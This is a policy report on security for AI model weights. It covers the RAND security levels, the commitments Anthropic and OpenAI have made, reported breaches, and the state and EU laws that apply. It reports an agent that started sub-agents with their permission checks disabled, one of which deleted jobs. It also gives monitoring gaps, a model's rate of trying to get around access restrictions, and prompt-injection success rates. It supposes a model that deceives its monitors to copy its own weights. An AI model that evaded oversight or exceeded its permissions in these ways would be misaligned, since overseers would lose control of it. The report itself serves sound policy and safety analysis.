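RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Many general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels so that each organisation can set its own requirements. RAND chose fixed levels because a theft from an AI company could harm people outside the company, and because governments need a way to compare what different companies mean by "secure". It acknowledges that a fixed list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses.

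The difference between SL3's definition and its list of measures matters little when a security team uses the list to plan its work, but it would matter if a law required developers to "meet SL3". Suppose one company carries out every measure in the benchmark and an employee still steals the weights, while another replaces one measure with something it considers equally good and nothing goes wrong. Only the first company complied with the list, but the second may have the better claim to have met SL3, because the level is defined by which attackers a system is likely to stop. A court could not settle the matter from RAND's text, which allows a company to reach the same goal in a different way.

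The word "likely" would also cause trouble, because the definitions don't give it a probability. A system that stops 90% of attempts by a given class of attacker seems to qualify, but attackers of that class who make ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator would have to say whether the standard applies to a single attack or to all attacks in a year.

Some of the measures are only examples, such as the 5% output cap, and RAND says that setting the right figure needs more research. RAND also borrows security measures from government standards for defence contractors and cloud services, but not the inspections and certificates that go with them. It does not say who should decide whether a company has reached a level, and it sets no procedure for losing one.

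The benchmarks date from 2024, and RAND expected them to need correction. Because AI has since made hackers more capable, a law that required the 2024 measures would hold companies to a list chosen for weaker attackers. If the law specified only the class of attacker to defend against, the duty would become stricter as attackers improved, but companies would be less certain what they had to do.

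## What developers promise on security and where they stand

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to protect their model weights and have publicly described some of their defences. Outsiders have published few tests of those defences, and the most specific claim about the security level the two companies have reached comes from unnamed sources.

### The current promises

Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework now in version 3.4, that it will maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft that it introduced in 2025. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives more detail about the attackers the company has in mind, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises that part.

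OpenAI makes its security promises in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is the company's own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is its safety framework under California's law and a public summary of the one it keeps under the EU's code of practice.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Insiders, but no class of outside attacker |
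| Triggers | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research | "High" and "Critical" capabilities trigger safeguards, but the governance framework ties no security measure to a capability tier |
| Main measures | Two-party approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, hardware security keys, approved software only | Encryption, multi-party approval, access logs, rate-limited interfaces, staff screening |
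| Status | Voluntary policy, with separate goals that are "not hard commitments" | One framework written to meet legal duties, one voluntary |

Anthropic names the attackers its security is meant to stop, so a theft of its weights by one of them, such as a criminal gang, could show that its protections had failed. OpenAI mostly lists measures, such as encryption and multi-party approval. If a gang stole its weights anyway, OpenAI might still have done everything its governance framework describes.

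A list of measures can be easier to audit than a claim about attackers, but only if it is specific. OpenAI says it limits the rate of access to model parameters but gives no figure, so readers cannot tell whether copying the weights would take hours or years.

California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the state could enforce the measures in OpenAI's governance framework. Anthropic says it uses separate compliance documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy contains Anthropic's most ambitious statements on security, but it is mainly a promise to the public.

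### How Anthropic's promise changed

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of 17 kinds of security control it planned for ASL-3, and called the list non-binding. The list is on the page that records changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a reason, a hardware key and approval. Researchers would work with tools that did not expose the weights directly. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for surveillance equipment.

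Anthropic later explained that, under the policy at the time, if a model passed a capability threshold, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, calls this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's measures keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the protections because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

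Version 2.2 also narrowed the promise. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. From 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The promise therefore probably no longer covered a skilled engineer who decided to steal the weights for personal gain.

How much the change matters depends on who counts as an insider. If the word means only Anthropic's staff and contractors, the company can at least vet and supervise the people it has excluded. If it also means employees of the cloud companies that host the weights, the exclusion covers many people Anthropic neither hires nor manages. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. The danger from insiders is well documented. A Reuters story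 in The Indian Express reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer whom prosecutors had accused of stealing AI secrets.

Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. It explained that the risk from AI depends on what several developers do, and that if one paused to add protections while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

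The two sets of measures differ sharply on weight security. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 both for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons and for models that could fully automate AI research. Its own plan would not oblige it to reach SL4 in either case. For the first kind of model, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For the second, its plan includes "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and logging of all critical development work. Anthropic has judged that models such as Opus 5.5 fall short of both thresholds.

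Anthropic also makes commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They are meant to keep it in line with the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. One covers the case where Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such a scenario applies.

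thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. That is a fair reading of the text, since outside review is compulsory only in limited cases. On the other hand, SL4 depends partly on hardware that does not yet fully exist, and a company that doubts it can reach a level on its own is more honest if it declines to promise it. The cost is that outsiders have less to hold Anthropic to.

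Anthropic publishes its security goals in a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). All full-time employees can read the full version. In April 2026, Anthropic marked the launch of its moonshot projects as complete because it had chosen two and begun work on them. This is evidence of effort, but the projects will not make the weights safer until they produce results.

### What Anthropic reports about its own defences

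In the August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who can combine previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer can yet withstand such attackers. Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible because it is embarrassing, but its claim about competitors is weaker, since it cannot inspect their defences and has an interest in not appearing to lag behind them.

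Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and AI is improving faster than defences are. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison each time a developer blocks misuse or distillation through its ordinary service.

The report lists ten controls on the weights. Several, including two-party approval and limits on outgoing data, resemble measures in RAND's SL3 and SL4 benchmarks. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so readers can't tell whether, for example, one person can override the two-party rule in an emergency. The redactions may be justified, since publishing the caveats might help an attacker, but they make the list weak evidence that Anthropic has reached a particular security level.

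Another episode in the same report shows that a control a developer says it uses may not be running. Anthropic uses filters to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges from contractors who help train its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. These filters do not protect the weights, but controls that do could also fail unnoticed.

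Anthropic's internal monitoring was also incomplete. Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletions. An agent that had copied files might have left no such trace, although other controls could have stopped the files from leaving. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

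Anthropic's monitor examines only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic. If it picks requests independently, an agent that makes 100 requests has an 18% chance of having at least one examined (1 − 0.998^100). This is far from the "eyes on everything" monitoring in the company's plan, although the plan ties that goal to the automated-research threshold.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its February risk report. Both exercises gave outsiders unusual access, but neither tested whether someone could steal the weights.

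### How OpenAI's promise changed

OpenAI has become more specific about its security measures. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote only that it had made "significant investments" in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights. In the governance framework 15 months later, it named measures for storage, access and staff. It also cited regular audits and attack exercises, as well as certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Certification provides an outside check on general security practice, but it does not establish that the weights would withstand an attack by a particular class of adversary.

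In the same framework, OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into tiers. The top cyber tier describes much the same abilities as the "Critical" level that GPT-6 Astra reached. A model in that tier would be worth far more to a thief than one in the lowest, yet OpenAI lists the same security measures for every tier. It says it applies resources according to risk, so the most dangerous models may well get stronger protection, but readers cannot tell from the framework when protection increases or how.

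OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has clearer triggers. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and that a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI introduced the governance framework as a document "focused on specific regulatory obligations". A company has reason to write such a document cautiously, because a regulator could accuse it of breaking any precise promise. OpenAI can also change the framework. It must assess the framework at least once a year, present material changes to two boards or their committees, and publish its reasons within 30 days of an update. The public should therefore find out if OpenAI weakens a security promise,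 but possibly only after the change has taken effect.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Cautious wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded their reasoning and supporting quotations for each score. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

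Protection against theft falls within a category called risk treatment, along with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score in that category was 21%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from not making promises that at least one competitor had already made.

Stelling and colleagues wanted each framework to link a measurable sign of danger to a measurable standard of protection. For example, a company might promise to pause work on a model that can find unknown software flaws unaided until an expert team with employee credentials has tried and failed to copy its weights. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and tended to promise to develop protections later without specifying them. All 12 companies scored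 below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

Like the completeness scores for model cards, these scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. The scores do not cover Anthropic's version 3 or OpenAI's governance framework, which came later. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, which is relevant to later changes. Anthropic at least recorded its narrowing of the insider promise in a public changelog.

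### The reported SL3 rating

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it could not independently verify the report. How reliable the ratings are depends on who the assessors were and whether they attacked the companies' systems or only reviewed documents and interviewed staff.

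Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Her statement may not independently confirm the report, because she could have relied on the same assessments. Anthropic's August admission supports part of the report more directly, because a company that does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers is not claiming SL4, and may not fully meet SL3.

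A company "just below SL3" might miss the level only on a detail, such as screening staff once a year when RAND's benchmark calls for every six months. It might also have weights that a crime syndicate could probably steal, which is the kind of theft SL3 exists to prevent. The rating is more informative about theft by states, since even a company fully at SL3 would not expect to stop a determined intelligence agency.

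Neither company offered a different rating in the replies reported at the time. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. These replies are compatible with the reported rating but do not confirm it, because companies often avoid discussing details of their security.

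If the report is right, progress has been slower than RAND thought it could be. When RAND (2024) announced its study, it listed priorities that included centralising copies of the weights, cutting the number of people with access and hiring outside attack teams. It said none was widely used but companies could carry out all of them within a year. One reason a company might not go further, according to Rosen, is that isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting staff access could all slow model development.

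### Staff warnings and break-ins

Some OpenAI employees thought the company was making that trade-off long before the rating appeared. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, made a similar point under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

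The most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. Three people also said that the company had not regularly reviewed internal tools, such as the closed environments where researchers test models, even though employees often modified them.

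OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the complaints were mostly about research know-how. But a thief can use such know-how to plan an attack on the weights.

Outsiders have shown that some of these concerns were justified. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company, which limits the breach but also fits the complaint that too much information was open to all employees. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, shared a memo with some board members warning that China could infiltrate the company.

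A more recent break-in was closer to a test. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop ten experienced attackers working for months, so the success of three people suggests that the systems they entered may not meet that standard. The break-in doesn't show how well OpenAI protects its weights, which the company says it stores elsewhere.

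Anthropic has had a similar case, but the facts are less clear. In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic account records. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters. Anthropic itself disclosed an earlier incident, in which contractors at outside vendors obtained a key that let them use an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They could send requests to the model but did not reach its weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

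In August 2026, the OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Two months later, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. OpenAI cited its recent actions as evidence that its security programme was working. After Reuters asked about the staff complaints, the company announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

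## What the laws require

SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report on each new frontier model by the day of release. New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. The EU requires more on security than the states do, but most of the required documents go to regulators, not the public.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international rules by the Washington research organisation CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 fits this pattern. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the legislature notes that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all report consistently or in enough detail.

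### Dates and main differences

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release, with machine-readable summaries | Mostly to regulators |
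| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same wording as California | Goes to the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice |
| Security of weights | Describe practices and follow them | Same | Same, from 2028 | Adequate protection |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |

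In December 2026, only the Californian and European rules apply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, but it will not require them to have a framework until 2028. This should make little practical difference, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

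The EU AI Act states the duties in broad terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### The smallest lawful report

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, whatever its revenue. The report has seven required items, and New York and Illinois list the same seven. An invented start-up, Heron Labs, could meet California's minimum in ten lines:

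1. Transparency report for Heron 1
2. Developer: Heron Labs
3. Website: the address of Heron Labs' home page
4. Contact: a form on that page for questions from the public
5. Release date: 1 March 2027
6. Languages: English and Spanish
7. Output: text
8. Intended uses: writing, research and software development
9. Restrictions: no unlawful use
10. Conditions: users must be 18 or over

The first two lines are optional, since the statute requires neither the model's name nor the developer's. The other eight lines cover the seven items, because restrictions and conditions on use are a single item. These lines cover intended use and part of the model details, out of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a model card.

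OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much the minimum leaves out.

| A customer's question | Heron Labs' report | OpenAI's card for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model carry out serious cyberattacks? | No answer | It reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level |
| Does it respect access restrictions? | No answer | In one test, it tried to get around them in 19% of runs |
| Can hidden instructions redirect it? | No answer | Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, with 15 tries at each |
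| How well does it answer clinicians' questions? | No answer | It scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional |
| What data did the developer train it on? | No answer | "Diverse datasets", none of them named |

These ten lines would meet the publication requirement even if Heron Labs had found that its model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the start-up has made no statement about that risk. If it added a line calling the model safe, the ban would apply to that line.

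California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company with little revenue may not be behind the frontier. A start-up could use investors' money to train a model comparable to Grok 4 before it had any customers. Its revenue for the previous calendar year would then be zero, and the ten-line report would be enough.

### What large developers must add

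A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. The statutes set no minimum length. A company could write: "We assessed the model for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It stayed below our thresholds. One outside evaluator took part. We completed the other steps in our framework." If all four sentences were true, a court might well accept them as summaries.

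SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its own framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and then to follow that description. The law doesn't specify any test, although Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, classifies it as a "testing requirement". A company that promises three rounds of expert testing must carry out all three, but it could have promised only one.

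The four summaries also cover a narrow class of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
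- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of a long system card, including material on accuracy, bias and performance at work, falls outside this definition, and so do most mistakes about those subjects. For example, the HealthBench error that OpenAI corrected in Astra's card concerned answers for clinicians, so SB 53's ban on false statements would not have applied even if the error had been deliberate. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, might have applied.

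Under all three state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The report on a covered model is therefore due on the first day of public access, whatever the developer calls the release. This would settle one of the older arguments about late model cards, which concerns releases labelled experimental, as Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research, so METR can test a model early without triggering a report. A developer might try to describe a large public trial as evaluation too, but this would be hard to defend if the users were paying customers.

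OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because other models outperformed it. That argument would fail under the state laws, which apply based on training compute. Developers have more freedom over updates. They must issue a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and their own frameworks explain how they decide when a change is large enough to require one.

Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that others can check claims about models more easily. This could reduce the inconsistency that Mamirov and colleagues found in cards on Hugging Face. However, the law sets no common format, so two companies could comply with files that a program could not compare.

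The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the state's minimum requirements may grow without another vote by the legislature. The office and the Illinois agency will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which identify a company's owners, addresses and contacts. Neither statute requires the statements to include training compute, although both let the agency ask for more information.

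### The EU's documents and their readers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It will see much that the state laws do not require anyone to publish.

| Document | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| US transparency report | Seven basic items; four summaries from large developers | The public |
| US summary of risks from internal use | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models the company uses itself | A state agency, in confidence |
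| EU summary of training content | The main sources of training data | The public |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Size, design, training method, data, compute, energy use, licence, intended uses | The AI Office and national authorities on request; a shorter set of items for companies building on the model |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | Risk tests, safeguards and the reasons for release | The AI Office; in some cases, the public gets a summary |

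The Model Documentation Form in the Code's transparency chapter applies to general-purpose models at every level of capability, except some open-source ones. It has fields for facts that OpenAI and Anthropic leave out of their cards, such as training compute. A company that builds a product on a model gets the items it needs for integration, but not the figures for compute or energy. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

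The Model Report applies only to the systemic-risk tier. A signatory must explain in the report why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Published model cards rarely include those conditions. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

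The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A customer in California can read the published card to learn how OpenAI tested a model, but an official in Brussels may have a fuller account that neither the customer nor a Californian regulator has seen.

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on documentation and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

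### Four kinds of security duty

A law can require a developer to describe its security practices, to follow those practices, to reach a stated goal, or to report a breach. The state laws impose three of these four duties.

| Duty | The three state laws | The EU |
|---|---|---|
| Describe practices | Large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | Signatories describe their security measures to the AI Office |
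| Follow the description | Large developers must comply with their frameworks | Signatories commit to implementing theirs |
| Reach a goal | None | The Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection"; signatories must name the attackers they defend against |
| Report a breach of weight security | Only if death or bodily injury results | Signatories report serious breaches within five days |

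The state laws list ten subjects that a framework must address, and one is security. The developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The clause covers both theft and sabotage, whether by insiders or outsiders. It does not cover the research methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, or distillation, which transfers no weights.

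The clause also applies only to large frontier developers. If Heron Labs' model were as capable as Astra, its weights would be just as useful to a thief, but none of the three states would require Heron Labs to describe how it protects them.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers in the systemic-risk tier to ensure "adequate" protection of both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code makes this broad standard more specific. A signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any others the company expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the first two groups. The Code does not explicitly require companies to be able to stop intelligence agencies, but a company that expects them to attack would have difficulty leaving them out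 of its goal.

The Code then lists measures, including encryption, restricted interfaces, staff screening, outside security reviews and a register of every device that holds weights. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, whereas a law built on RAND's SL3 list might penalise a company for doing so.

OpenAI's public governance framework does not mention outside attackers. This does not put the company in breach of the Code, because the fuller version it keeps for the EU may mention them. But Californians cannot read the security goal that OpenAI must give European regulators.

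The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together move US regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The comparison is reasonable for safety frameworks and incident reports, but not for the security of weights, where the states let each company choose its own standard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the conservative think tank AEI, offers a reason to prefer the American approach. It argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

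### A truthful account of weak security

Suppose a large developer truthfully states in its published framework that it keeps unreleased weights on ordinary company servers behind passwords, trains its staff once a year, and does not expect to stop professional hackers. The developer probably complies with California's security clause, because it has described its practices and is following them.

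The act sets no minimum level of security. The attorney general could argue that it implies one, because the framework must describe how the company incorporates recognised standards and reduces catastrophic risks. The legislature also wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", and it told courts to construe the act liberally. But the remark about due care appears in the findings, not among the duties, and a court would have to invent the minimum itself. New York's demand for detail would probably make companies describe their security at greater length without improving it.

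Suppose a second developer promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, and an engineer makes one without those approvals. This developer has broken its framework and the law, although its weights are much safer than the first developer's. A cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. If it weakened the framework, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would expose the change to criticism but not prevent it.

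In the EU, the first developer would almost certainly fail if it had signed the Code, because the Code requires a security goal that covers both outside attackers and insiders. If it had not signed, the Commission would have to show that passwords and annual training were not "adequate" for a model with systemic risk. That should not be difficult here, but it would be harder for a company at about SL2.

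### Weights due for open release

None of the three statutes defines "unreleased model weights". The phrase could mean weights that the developer has not published, or the weights of a model that it has not yet put on sale. On the second reading, Anthropic could leave the weights of Claude Opus 5.5 out of its framework as soon as customers could use the model through an interface, even though the files never left its control. The first reading fits the wording and purpose better, since selling access to a model does not release its weights.

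If a developer plans to publish a model's weights on 1 June, its framework has to cover them in May because they are still unreleased. The framework could allow weaker protection shortly before publication. A theft in May would harm the developer less than the theft of a model it meant to keep, but the thief might get a version that lacked its final safety training. After publication, the developer may still hold earlier versions that were never trained to refuse dangerous requests. Those versions are unreleased, so the framework has to cover them too.

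Sharing weights with a limited group is harder to classify. Meta did this in 2023, when it gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers. If a developer did the same with a covered model, Illinois law would not count the access as deployment if it was mainly for research, so no transparency report would be required. California's exception mentions only development and evaluation, so whether a report was required there would depend on what the researchers were doing. It is also unclear whether weights are still "unreleased" once several hundred outsiders have copies.

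The EU Code is more precise. A signatory must protect a model's weights until it makes them publicly available for download or securely deletes them. Models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download are exempt. This exemption will cover more models as open-weight models improve, and a company's duty to protect a model could end as soon as a competitor releases the weights of a better one. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they can already download. This is less convincing for a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at, say, finding software flaws. Whether such a model is exempt largely depends on how the signatory compares the two models.

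Under the state laws, publishing weights counts as deployment because it lets others copy and modify the model. A developer that publishes weights must therefore provide the same transparency report as a company that sells access.

### A theft that has hurt nobody yet

All three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. Unauthorised access to, modification of, or removal of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that finds a complete copy of its best model on a criminal's server therefore does not have to report it to the state under this clause unless someone has been killed or injured as a result.

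Suppose a company discovers a theft on 1 March. On 1 June the thieves use the model in an attack that injures someone, and on 1 July the company learns that its model was used. Its report is due in New York and Illinois by 4 July and in California by 16 July. Under the EU Code, it would have been due by 6 March. The company may never learn that its model was used, because a stolen model runs on computers the company cannot monitor.

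Under the emergency rule, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury. But a theft of model weights is not a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt, so the rule, read literally, would not require a warning before then, when it could do the most good.

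Other parts of the definition cover a few of these cases. One applies to harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes property damage above $1 billion. A gang might use stolen weights for a cyberattack that cost $2 billion and injured nobody. That part would apply if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight, but it might not if gang members had directed each step.

Another part, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server could therefore trigger a report the same week, but a spy who copied the same files would not.

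California uses a wider definition in its chapter on whistleblowers, where a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. The wider definition affects which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. An employee in that group can report a theft that caused no harm to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that it creates a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The state might therefore learn of a theft that the company had no duty to disclose.

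The legislatures may have added the condition about injury to prevent trivial reports. Without it, "unauthorized access" could include an engineer briefly having the wrong permissions. But the legislatures could have excluded such cases by requiring a report only when a usable copy of the weights leaves the company. New York's new office may be able to add such a requirement through its rules.

Even in the EU, the duty to report stolen weights depends on the Code of Practice. The Code's five-day reporting deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model's weights leave the company. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could argue that it need not report a theft that causes no such harm.

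State agencies keep individual incident reports confidential, but each must produce an anonymised annual summary. These summaries are due from 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and a year after that in Illinois. If the definition of an incident is applied as written, a year with no recorded thefts could mean that no weights were stolen, or only that no company connected a theft to an injury.

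### A model that never leaves the company

A developer that uses a frontier model only for its own work does not deploy it, so it owes no transparency report in any of the three states. But the security clause clearly applies to a large developer's internal model, since its weights are unreleased on any reading. The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively in-house and manages the risk that a model will evade oversight there.

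Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer can choose the other schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services, but New York's office must agree to it. If Anthropic is right that some forms of misalignment are more dangerous inside the company than outside it, these confidential summaries may matter more than the public reports, though like those reports they can be short.

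EU law is less clear about models used only inside a company. The duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on providers that place them on the EU market. A recital, which guides interpretation of the Act but creates no duties, suggests that purely internal use is exempt if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The same recital then says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If a company used an unreleased model only to automate its research and claimed the exemption, the Commission could cite that second statement against it.

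SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company building a secret model for the military might therefore have to tell California less about it than about an ordinary internal model. A smaller frontier developer that keeps its model in-house does not have to file regular reports with the state and must contact it only after a critical safety incident.

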